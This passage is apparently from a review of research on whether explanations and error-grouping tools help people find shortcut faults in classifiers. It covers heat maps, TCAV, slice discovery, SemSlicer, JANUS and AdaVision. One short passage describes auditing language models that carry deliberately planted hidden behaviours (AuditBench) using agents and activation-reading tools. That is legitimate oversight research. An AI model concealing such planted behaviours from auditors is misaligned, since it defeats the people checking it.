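The heat maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as strongly when the model ignored it. With the plain gradient, the sound model's heat map was even closer to the ideal for a shortcut model than the shortcut model's own heat map was. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The difference between the two models was generally larger on hand X-rays, at 0.81 against 0.61 for guided backpropagation.

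Blur was much harder to detect. Even a heat map that highlights the background does not show whether the model is using the blur or something in the scene. It is unclear how much harder blur was to detect, because the paper's appendix also lists much higher scores for blur on hand X-rays, under a label it does not define.

The researchers also compared heat maps from shortcut and sound models on clean images, which may be all an unsuspecting reviewer has. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. Their numbers support this poorly for three of the four methods, because the similarity on dog breeds was only about 0.4, so the two models' heat maps did look different. A better argument is that a reviewer normally has just one model, and an odd heat map of an untagged image gives no hint that a tag is the problem.

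TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, they could not distinguish the shortcut models from the sound ones. A method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

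The ranking of training examples worked well if the reviewer started from an image with the planted background. In the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues examined 50 such images and found that, on average, 91% of the most influential 1% of training images had the planted background too. But a common check on such rankings can mislead. Reviewers may count how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image, assuming that a good model learns from similar cases. A shortcut can raise this count and make the faulty model look better, because all the training images with the planted background belong to one class.

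### Testers who judged by the labels

For their 2020 user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning. They asked participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed that the model predicted for each and a heat map. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell, and gave their reasons. The median ratings were:

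| Heat map | Sound model | Shortcut model | Mislabelled-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The SmoothGrad and integrated-gradients medians in the last column may be swapped. SmoothGrad's average in the appendix is 1.31, which is impossible if its median was 2.

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on mislabelled data, overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. The same was true of a model whose final layer the researchers had reset to random values, and of a model tested on breeds absent from its training data. The heat maps contributed little to these rejections.

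These faults were easy to see from the models' predicted labels. The mislabelled-data model had been trained on completely random labels, so it could hardly have been right except by luck. Real datasets usually have fewer wrong labels. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers mislabelled only 10% of the training images in the bird-and-dog task, and the model still classified 88% of test images correctly. A tester who saw a few of its predictions might notice nothing unusual.

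The shortcut model was a better test of the heat maps. In training, each breed had its own background, such as a waterfall for Saint Bernards. The researchers tested the model on images with the same backgrounds, so it could be expected to get the breeds right. Participants who saw gradient or SmoothGrad heat maps were still less willing to sell it than the sound model. Its average rating was 2.4 with the gradient and 2.0 with SmoothGrad, compared with 3.9 and 3.8 for the sound model. Most participants said the heat map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. This is some evidence that heat maps can help, although opinions varied and some people recommended the model anyway. With integrated gradients, the shortcut model's average was slightly higher than the sound model's, at 3.1 compared with 2.8.

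The study had no group without heat maps, so the strange photographs may have caused some of the suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may rely on labels less in tasks they know nothing about. Most people who can recognise a beagle can't tell whether a model has misjudged the age of a child's bones.

### With and without a warning

The 2022 study added a group that saw only the model's predictions, and tested whether a warning helps. Its 200 participants ranged from 30 machine-learning researchers to 52 people with no knowledge of the field. Adebayo and colleagues randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5, with these medians:

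| Explanation | Unwarned: sound | Unwarned: shortcut | Warned: sound | Warned: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut model. The explanations had some effect, since the median rating was 3 with each of them and 4 without any. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided tester may well let the model through. People who saw ranked training examples were just as unsure about the sound model, so that method seems to have made them more doubtful in general.

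Among people who had been warned, only those with TCAV rejected the shortcut model. The researchers conclude that TCAV works for visible signals when people know about them in advance. The published medians combine the signals, so the evidence that TCAV fails for blur comes mainly from the tests without people. A warning alone did not help. People who had been warned but saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 and the sound model 3, perhaps because the shortcut model's labels looked right.

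The one success is of limited use, because anyone who already suspects the tag can test its effect without an explanation, by adding it to other images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers calculated the spurious score this way. An explanation would be most valuable if it led people to suspect the tag in the first place, and none of the three methods did this reliably.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, reports a large experiment with more encouraging results. Heat maps helped people detect a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, though they did not help people understand the model's failures in another task. The thesis suggests that heat maps show which part of an image affects a model's output, but not what the model detects there. This might explain the different results, since someone who sees a highlighted patch of snow can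 easily guess that the model is using snow, but blur is harder to guess. The thesis also found that standard automatic scores for explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped people, which is a reason to give the user studies more weight than the similarity scores.

### When people can see and correct the real reasons

Explanations have worked better for a much simpler kind of model. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a program that sorts messages into two folders, shows users exactly why it chose a folder and lets them correct its reasons. They call this approach explanatory debugging (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015).

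The program uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message $d$ and a folder $c$,

$$\Pr(c \mid d) \propto \Pr(c) \prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

where $\Pr(c)$ is the share of the labelled messages that are in the folder, $\Pr(w_n \mid c)$ is how common word $n$ is there, and $f_n$ is how often the word occurs in the new message. The program displays both parts of the calculation. A bar chart compares the sizes of the folders, and the words in the message appear larger the more strongly they favour one folder. A separate chart lists every word that the model uses, including words that are not in the current message.

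Users can add words to this chart, remove them, or drag a word's bar up or down. Raising the bar for "goalie" in the hockey folder has the same effect as if the word had occurred there more often. The correction therefore enters the formula that the display explains, and users immediately see which predictions change.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to improve a model that separated messages about hockey from those about baseball. The model started with five labelled messages on each topic, and another 1,185 were available to label. Forty people used the full program, while the other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations.

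Afterwards, participants predicted how a similar model would sort 12 short messages and explained why. People who had used the full program scored 15.8 out of 24 for their reasons, compared with 10.4 for the others. About three quarters of the difference came from words that happened to appear in the training messages but had no obvious connection to the topic, for which the scores were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. Such words are much like the hospital tag, so this is good evidence that ordinary users can recognise unexpected signals if the display lists them. However, the group with explanations also had a chart of the model's words during the test, so the result shows that they could read the chart, but not how much they would have understood without it.

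The effect on the models was mixed. Kulesza and colleagues measured it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The explanation group's models scored 0.85 and the other group's 0.77, although the explanation group had labelled only 47 messages each on average and the other group 182. When the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the order reversed, with 0.87 for the explanation group and 0.94 for the other. Explanations made each correction more effective, but labelling nearly four times as many messages produced better models when every word was used.

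This success is compatible with the failures with images because the two settings differ. The email program started with ten words and displayed the actual quantities in its formula, whereas each X-ray image had about 89,000 pixels and the heat maps only approximated what a deep network was doing with them. The email program's chart also listed all the words at once, so users did not have to guess which one to investigate. They knew from the start that the model made mistakes, since their task was to fix them. The email experiment cannot separate the benefit of seeing the model's reasons from the benefit of being able to change them.

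Some researchers have tried to bring this kind of control to images with concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through a set of concepts that people can inspect. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in four image classifiers so that the researchers could remove them. The study had only six sessions, and the instruction to look for spurious concepts warned the students that there might be some.

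### Newer tools and hidden faults

Recent studies with people have not settled whether newer tools help an unsuspecting reviewer. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) show that extra information can make people's judgments worse. They built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

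Eighty-three people saw the model's predictions for eight candidates, with different amounts of other information. One group saw only the candidate's profile and basic facts about the model. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates as well. All the information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Its over-reliance was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Across all groups, three people partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody identified it fully.

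Correll and colleagues deliberately chose unhelpful information, so their result can't be used to judge explanations that do reveal a model's reasons. It does show that people may not notice when an explanation leaves out the important part. If participants could have changed a candidate's race and seen the prediction flip, many would probably have found the fault.

Another recent paper, *DEXTER* (2025), presents a method that generates written reports on image classifiers. It had 100 online workers rate how far the reports reflected the presence or absence of bias in models with and without a planted gender bias. This tests whether a report is clear to someone who already knows to look for bias, so it is closer to the warned condition than the unwarned one.

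Sparse autoencoders, among the most prominent newer tools, break a model's internal activations into many features. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, and nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to extract 6,144 features from a classifier of news articles. Their program ranks the features by how often the model is wrong on the articles that activate them, so each feature is in effect a slice. Five PhD students explored the classifier for 30 minutes each and generally found the rankings helpful. But some features had no clear meaning, and the short extracts shown were sometimes not enough to tell whether the model or the label was wrong. The classifier had no planted fault, so the study measured the tool's usability, not whether people found the right problem.

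Much of the testing on hidden faults now uses AI agents as investigators. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, explains that this is practical because human auditors are scarce and researchers cannot repeat a test with people who already know the answer. Agents let researchers compare many tools, but a tool that helps an agent might not help a person.

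Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had AI agents predict how language models would behave, with and without tools that read the models' activations. Such tools clearly helped with narrow faults that researchers had trained into a model. On more natural behaviour, none of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, because useful clues were offset by missing or misleading ones. The image studies used a different kind of model, but any success at finding a tag that researchers added to every image in a class may likewise not carry over to natural faults.

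Another approach is to have software list the suspected shortcuts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that extracts concepts from an image model and examines how they change when the model's errors are corrected. Suppose a model recognises water birds by the water behind them. Correcting a missed water bird tends to strengthen the water concept, and correcting a land bird mistaken for a water bird tends to weaken it. Concepts that are part of the bird change more evenly. Suppressing the suspected shortcuts considerably improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in two standard datasets.

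A person still has to decide whether a suspicious concept is a shortcut. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that unusual reasoning in a medical model can be clinically valid, and that telling valid reasoning from a shortcut often requires an expert. A mark that appears in only a few X-rays could be a hospital's label or a rare sign of disease.

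## An object detector whose errors were grouped by algorithm

People reviewing the X-ray classifiers first had to notice that something was wrong. Developers often have labelled test images, so they already know which ones the model got wrong, and the hard part is seeing what those images have in common. Tags for weather, lighting and so on would let them compare the model's accuracy from tag to tag, but most image collections have no such tags, and nobody can list in advance every tag that might matter.

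Slice discovery algorithms search automatically for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly. Their designers expected a person to look at each group and describe the weakness behind it. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues tested such descriptions and found that about half of those they could check were true. A description that fitted its group well was no more likely to be true than one that fitted badly.

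### How the algorithms form groups

The algorithms they tested, Domino and PlaneSpot, follow the same four steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar images get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images with similar embeddings, while also taking account of the model's errors.
3. The program ranks the groups by how badly the model does on them and returns the worst.
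4. A person looks at the images in each group and writes down what they share.

The last step turns a group of images into a failure hypothesis, such as "the model misses trains in snow".

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took their embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images paired with text. To form the groups, Domino looks for slices $S_j$ that give a high value, across all images, to

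$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)\,\big[P(y \mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $z$ is an image's embedding, $y$ is its true label and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the embedding matters. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups in which the model makes the same prediction throughout, so the algorithm tends to separate trains that the model missed from similar trains that it found. Johnson and colleagues used the default value of 10.

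*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the tested model's internal activations as the embedding. PlaneSpot compresses them to two coordinates, because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions, and adds the model's confidence as a third. It then ranks each group by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors, which favours large groups. A group with 40 errors in 100 images scores 16, while one with 10 errors in 10 images scores 10.

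The choice of embedding affects which weaknesses an algorithm can find. In tests on photographs with trained classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues recovered planted weak groups much less accurately from the classifier's own activations than from CLIP embeddings. The difference was much smaller when the weakness came from a shortcut, probably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it internally.

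Both teams measured success by whether an algorithm recovered weak groups the researchers already knew about. Domino recovered them in 36% of 1,235 test settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. PlaneSpot often did better than existing methods, including Domino, in Plumb and colleagues' own tests. Neither result shows whether a person looking at the groups would draw the right conclusion, and Eyuboglu and colleagues left user studies to later work.

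### Fifteen students and 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues trained a small image network on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They call it an object detector, although it only decides whether an object is in the picture, not where. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and studied the photographs in which the model missed them. Unlike the X-ray experiments, this one had no planted faults.

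For each object, the researchers took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, and made four comparison groups by picking missed photographs at random. This gave 60 groups. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups, and three students saw each group. They did not know which algorithm had produced it.

A student first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the model's average accuracy on it. For each group, the student then saw 20 photographs, with the model's misses outlined in red. The student wrote one description that covered as many of the 20 as possible, marked the photographs that fitted it and rated how hard the group was to describe. This produced 180 hypotheses.

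Earlier studies had mostly stopped at this point, but Johnson and colleagues then checked each hypothesis on a fresh sample of photographs. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They chose the photographs without knowing how well the model had done on them or which algorithm had led to the description. They called a hypothesis correct if the model's accuracy on this sample was at least 20 percentage points below its average for the object.

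Even simple descriptions needed interpretation. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers counted a picture only if it included a person and either the person or the giraffe was holding food.

For 44 of the 180 hypotheses, they could not find the 15 matching photographs they required. The first row below gives the results for the other 136. The next two rows give the results of alternative checks, and the last row covers all 180.

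| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses, main check | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Correct when compared with every photograph of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Correct with a different search for matching photographs | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Photographs out of 20 that fitted the description | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

In the main check, only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead could easily be chance, and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Random errors also led to some correct hypotheses, which makes sense because a real weakness causes more than its share of the errors, so a student may notice it in a random sample.

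Domino's success looks less impressive when the untestable hypotheses are counted. Only nine of them came from random errors, so the algorithms' groups apparently led students to describe rarer kinds of photographs. If untestable hypotheses count as unconfirmed, about half of the students' hypotheses for Domino were confirmed, compared with about a third for PlaneSpot and 30% for random errors. A hypothesis about a rare kind of photograph may still be true, but a developer would have to collect more examples to test it.

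The percentages also depend on how the researchers calculated the average. In the main check, they estimated it from the 100 photographs that CLIP rated most similar to a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". These tend to be clear, typical views. The model found broccoli in 88% of them but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. A group with 60% accuracy could therefore count as a weakness even though the model did slightly better on it than on broccoli in general. The researchers chose this comparison because CLIP probably also returns clear views when it searches for photographs that match a hypothesis. That is reasonable, but when they used every photograph of the object instead, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37% overall.

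Domino's advantage over random errors was significant under all three checks, so it is better supported than any of the individual percentages, but it comes from one model and 15 students. The verdicts on individual hypotheses are also noisy, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 15 photographs has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

### Why a consistent group can mislead

Researchers had often judged slice discovery by whether the groups it produced were coherent, meaning that the images in a group shared an obvious feature. But even when someone can describe nearly all the images in a high-error group, the model may still do well on other images that fit the description.

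Suppose a detector finds 70% of all trains, and also 70% of the 200 trains in snow. Snow makes no difference, but the detector still misses 60 trains in snow. A slice discovery tool might display 20 photographs of trains in snow, including 18 in which the detector missed the train. The group is coherent, and the detector's accuracy on it is 10%. Anyone who saw it would suspect a problem with snow, and a company might delay a product's launch in cold regions or spend months collecting winter photographs.

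The display is misleading because the tool selected photographs partly because the detector had made errors on them. It leaves out most of the 140 snowy trains that the detector found. Plumb and colleagues had described the same risk a year earlier, using the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A tool that returns only the other 10% makes the model appear to fail on every photograph of that kind.

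The students' results fit this explanation. For hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot groups, Johnson and colleagues found that the number of photographs fitting a description had a correlation of only 0.08 with the drop in the model's accuracy on the new sample, and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. Of the hypotheses whose descriptions fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. PlaneSpot's groups were as coherent as Domino's, and students found them about as easy to describe, yet they led to fewer correct hypotheses.

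With fewer than 100 hypotheses in the comparison, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one is unlikely. A developer therefore still needs to check a group even when it is neat.

It is less certain that selecting errors caused the false hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues offer this explanation but did not test it by changing how the tools select images. Domino strongly prioritizes separating errors from correct predictions, yet it led to the most correct hypotheses. Other differences between the algorithms, such as the use of CLIP, may have mattered more.

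### Different descriptions of the same group

Three students described each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups. For one of these, all three wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. For another 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

This is partly because the definition of equivalence was strict. "Children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" counted as different, because a child can be near broccoli without eating it. On the other hand, two people compared the descriptions, and a match counted if either of them saw one. Different descriptions can also both be correct, since a model may do badly both on broccoli on pizza and on broccoli covered in cheese.

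The disagreement is a problem mainly for a developer who asks only one person. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could collect several hypotheses about the same group and discuss them. The team could then test each one, which would also show whether a narrower or broader description fits the model's errors better.

### Checking every matching case

If the developer could find all 200 snowy trains, they would see that the hypothesis about snow is false. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool for this kind of check on text. The user writes a description, and a language model decides whether each item in a dataset fits it. The user can then measure accuracy on all the items that fit, including those the model being tested got right.

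Simple keyword searches are a poor way to find comments on a topic. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only about 6% of the comments about location. A longer list of phrases, which the researchers wrote after reading many of the comments, found 65%. SemSlicer can recognise that a comment about being far from the beach is about location, without anyone listing that phrase.

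Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known, drawn from four text datasets. The best fully automatic version had an average F1 score of 0.72, so its groups contained many mistakes, but they were still good enough for finding weaknesses. Models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm. Sorting 6,000 comments by whether they fit one description cost less than $2, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

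Only one practitioner tried SemSlicer in the study, a researcher comparing language models' judgments with those of different groups of people. The researcher had asked for texts about gender, but many of the results merely contained gendered pronouns. After seeing them, the researcher realised they were really interested in imbalances of power and ran a new search, which took seven minutes. Checking a hypothesis can therefore also show that its wording was wrong. The session had no comparison group, so it does not establish whether SemSlicer helps people form more correct hypotheses.

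Johnson and colleagues suggest an easier remedy: showing people counter-examples, which are cases that fit the description but that the model got right. In the train example, a random sample of 20 snowy trains would include about 14 that the detector found. Several students had wanted to see more than the 20 photographs in the group, and one wanted to search for others to find out "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Existing search tools often return the cases most similar to those that suggested the hypothesis, which could strengthen a false belief. Johnson and colleagues did not test whether counter-examples correct such beliefs.

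*VISLIX*, by Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), presents a tool for finding faults in object detectors, which mark where objects are in an image. The tool groups a detector's errors, adds nearby correct detections to each group, and then calculates how well the detector does on it. Users can also define their own groups, by selecting images or describing them in words, and see the detector's results on them. Yan and colleagues designed the tool with two industry experts and evaluated it through an expert study and three use cases. Other tools let users generate new test cases, which helps when the existing data contain too few matching examples.

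### Naming features before looking for errors

Another approach labels every image with named features first, then searches for errors. In *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), a language model that can also read images proposes attributes, such as background clutter or whether something is blocking the object. The language model then tags every image, including those the tested model got right, and a search program measures accuracy on each combination of tags. In the train example, the program would therefore measure 70% accuracy in snow and would not report a weakness.

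The drawback is that HiBug2 reports too many groups for anyone to investigate them all. It keeps any combination of attributes with at least ten images and reports those on which the model does much worse than its average. With combinations of three attributes, it reported 384 to 1,086 weak groups for three bear classifiers, and 2,014 to 4,808 for four object detectors. Many of these groups must overlap.

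Some of these groups probably look weak by chance. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, it will get five or fewer right in a random set of ten images about 15% of the time. A search through thousands of small groups will therefore find many that look weak even when nothing is wrong.

The groups contain useful information overall. Chen and colleagues gave one detector 500 extra training images, chosen from the kinds of image on which it had done worst. Its score on a separate test set rose from 0.651 to 0.683, while adding 500 random images instead raised it only to 0.655. Their main experiments had no human participants, so they do not show whether a person could pick out the real weaknesses from the list.

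*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical check. Its program first writes hypotheses, such as that a detector misses bicycles lying on the ground. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the description, and the program tests whether errors become more common as the fit improves. This is a sensible test, because a real problem with bicycles on the ground should be clearest where the bicycle is most obviously on the ground. But the main version searches many stretches of the scores for the steepest rise in errors, and that rise can be steep by chance.

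GH-ESD's precision on detection tasks was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative, on a benchmark of weaknesses that three senior researchers had defined. To build the benchmark, the team replaced all errors outside the defined weaknesses with correct answers. Real detectors also make many scattered mistakes, so the task is harder in practice. The experiments compared algorithms and tested whether the groups helped repair models, but did not test what users would conclude.

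### Weak groups that arise by chance

A tool that measures every group completely can still produce chance findings. If someone examines many groups and reports the weakest, they use the same data to choose the group and to measure how weak it is. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this with a procedure called JANUS, which splits the test cases in two, looks for weak groups in one half and checks them in the other.

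In the first half, JANUS compares error rates for cases with and without each property, such as a long question. It then shuffles the property's labels among the cases and repeats the comparison to estimate how large a gap can arise by chance. It tests properties with unusually large gaps again in the second half, and reports one only if the gap there is in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

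The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, with 160 questions that required looking up codes in tables. They made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model was wrong on 65% of these and 7.5% of the others. The gap was 67 percentage points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second. Some smaller gaps grew from the first half to the second, but the largest of many gaps usually shrinks on new data because it was the largest partly by luck.

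Checking the findings on the second half of the data removed most of the false ones. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in this dataset so that no real pattern remained, the first stage still reported at least one pattern 11% of the time. The second check cut this to 3.3%. A standard statistical correction followed by the same check did better, at 1.4%, so the separate data seem more valuable than JANUS's way of shuffling.

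Splitting the data also makes real weaknesses harder to find. In simulations with 80 cases in each half, JANUS confirmed a true gap of ten percentage points only 3.3% of the time. The gap had to reach about 36 points before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of simulations. JANUS confirmed no weaknesses on two public benchmarks, but the model could still have moderate weaknesses on both. Likewise, if a developer checks a hypothesis on a few dozen cases and finds no clear gap, the model may still be unsafe to use on that kind of case.

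### Finding the reason for a weak group

A confirmed weakness may have several possible causes. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to identify the cause using concept bottleneck models. A bird classifier of this kind might first predict the bird's size, wing colour and surroundings, then choose a label from those predictions. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that would most change the model's answers if altered, then groups errors with similar mistakes in those concepts.

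One group contained land birds that the model had classified as water birds. The photographs had water in the background, and the model had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. The combination of size and background explains the errors better than the background alone, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

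In another group, the model had predicted every important concept correctly but still chose the wrong label, because that combination was rare in training. A developer would fix the first fault by improving the model's recognition of size, and the second by adding training examples of the rare combination.

CB-SLICE recovered known weak groups more accurately than Domino on all four datasets in the study, however the concept model was trained. But it works only with concept bottleneck models and needs concept labels that cover the cause of the errors. The main experiments did not include users. CB-SLICE also builds its groups entirely from errors, so the problem with the snowy trains remains. The named concepts may explain why the model failed on the birds in a group, but a user still has to find other birds that fit the description and count how many the model gets right.

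## Testing tools that lead from one failure to a class of failures

To measure how often a model fails on some kind of case, a tester needs enough cases of that kind, and a test set may contain only a few. Slice discovery can't supply more, because it only groups errors already in the test set. Several testing tools find or write new cases. The tester starts from a known or suspected failure, the tool produces similar cases and runs the model on them, and the tester marks the wrong outputs.

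AdaVision helps people get from one failure to a class of failures in models that work with images. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), 40 people used it to test models that were strong at the time. The participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that did not learn from their feedback.

### How AdaVision finds more of the same

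In AdaVision, the tester types a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP, an image-and-text model, turns the phrase into an embedding, and AdaVision retrieves the images with the closest embeddings from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. It then runs the model being tested on those images, and the tester marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.

The next search draws on those marks. AdaVision picks up to three marked images, favouring those on which the model was confidently wrong, and blends their embeddings into a single one, $q_i$. It then mixes this with the embedding of the topic's name, $q_t$:

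$$q = \frac{q_i \sin(\theta - u\theta) + q_t \sin(u\theta)}{\sin\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When $u$ is close to 1, the search is based almost entirely on the topic's name, and when $u$ is close to 0, it returns images that look like the earlier failures. If the model missed a stop sign half covered in snow, the next batch will probably include more snowy signs, and the tester can rename the topic to match.

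AdaVision also trains two small classifiers on the tester's marks, one to predict failures and one to predict off-topic images. It shows the likely failures first, so the tester can skip the likely passes once the predictions seem reliable.

The tool uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to suggest new topics. It first sends standard prompts, such as a request for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. It then combines the replies with the topics on which the tested model has failed most so far, and prompts GPT-3 for more. Many of the suggestions can be useless without doing much harm, because the tester chooses which ones to explore.

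Gao and colleagues first tested the image search without users, on 12 broad topics such as "a photo of a broom". One of the researchers marked 100 images per topic from the adaptive search and 100 from a search by name alone. The adaptive search found more failures because it found others quickly once it had a few to work from. The tool therefore helps more with finding further failures than with finding the first one.

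### Forty testers

All 40 participants had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an image classifier, ViT-H/14, on pictures of bananas and brooms. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a model that writes captions, using scenes from kitchens and primary schools. Everyone did one round with the full tool and one with a reduced version, in random order and with a different category each time. The reduced version searched only by the topic's name and had no topic suggestions or predicted marks. Rounds lasted 20 minutes, or 15 for the detector.

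The researchers defined failure strictly so that testers could not count trivial errors. The classifier failed only if it named an object that was nowhere in the picture, so "china cabinet" was a correct answer for a photograph of wine bottles in a china cabinet. The detector failed only if it missed every bicycle or stop sign in the image. For captions, testers ignored mistakes about number, colour, age and gender, and counted only errors that would badly mislead a visually impaired person.

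A topic counted as a bug once it contained ten failures, or eight for the detector. Testers then had to move on, so they could not raise their totals by staying on a single weakness.

With the full tool, 28 of the 40 testers found at least one bug, compared with 16 using the reduced version. Twelve found two or more bugs with the full tool, compared with one tester using the reduced version. The difference in the number of failures was statistically significant on all three tasks and ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 standard deviations. Testers rated the difficulty of the search at 3.1 out of 5 with the full tool and 4.1 with the reduced version.

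Several of the bugs were shortcuts. The classifier tended to predict "microwave" when an image showed a kitchen worktop, and "cauldron" when it showed a witch's hat. The detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

The two versions differed in three features, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The reduced version was also a fairly good tool, since it searched five billion images and showed the model's output on each. Most testers said they could not have found these bugs with their existing tools, but Gao and colleagues did not compare AdaVision with those tools.

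### Failure rates on new images

Ten failures in a topic show that the topic contains ten failures. They don't show how often the model fails there, because AdaVision was looking for images that resembled earlier failures. Gao and colleagues measured the rate separately on 30 topics, five for each of six kinds of object. They searched for each topic by name, left out the images that testers had already seen, and checked the first 50 that fitted. They did the same with groups from Domino, using captions that a program had written. The average failure rates were:

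| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain topic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino groups, two ways of writing captions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 25.5% and 20.4% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics were real weaknesses. ViT-H/14 failed on them about 20 times as often as on plain pictures of the same objects. ResNet-50, an older classifier, also often failed on them, although nobody had used AdaVision to search for its failures. A tester who had just watched ViT-H/14 fail ten times might have expected a much lower success rate than it had, though, since it was right on more than 70% of the images in an average topic.

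The comparison with Domino is less informative. AdaVision's testers could search billions of images, while Domino was limited to the errors in ImageNet's validation set, where these classifiers did well. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six objects. Between a third and three fifths of Domino's captions made no sense or did not mention the object, and the researchers excluded these from the averages. The study by Johnson and colleagues probably gives Domino a better chance, because people looked at the groups and wrote the descriptions.

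### Choosing which messages to check

AdaVision's testers were specialists who had an hour for testing. People who use an email filter have a fixed set of messages and may be willing to check only a few. Groce and colleagues compared three rankings for choosing those few. The first put the messages the classifier was least confident about at the top, the second those least like its training examples, and the third those containing the fewest of the 20 most informative words.

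The study's 48 participants were not computer science students and had taken at most an introductory course in the subject. They looked for mistakes in messages that a classifier had sorted into four topics: cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. Each set had 200 messages, 30 of them misfiled, and participants had ten minutes per set. Everyone used all three rankings and a version with no ranking. On average, they found 12.2 mistakes with the confidence ranking, 10.3 with the unfamiliarity ranking, 10.0 with the ranking based on informative words and 6.5 with no ranking.

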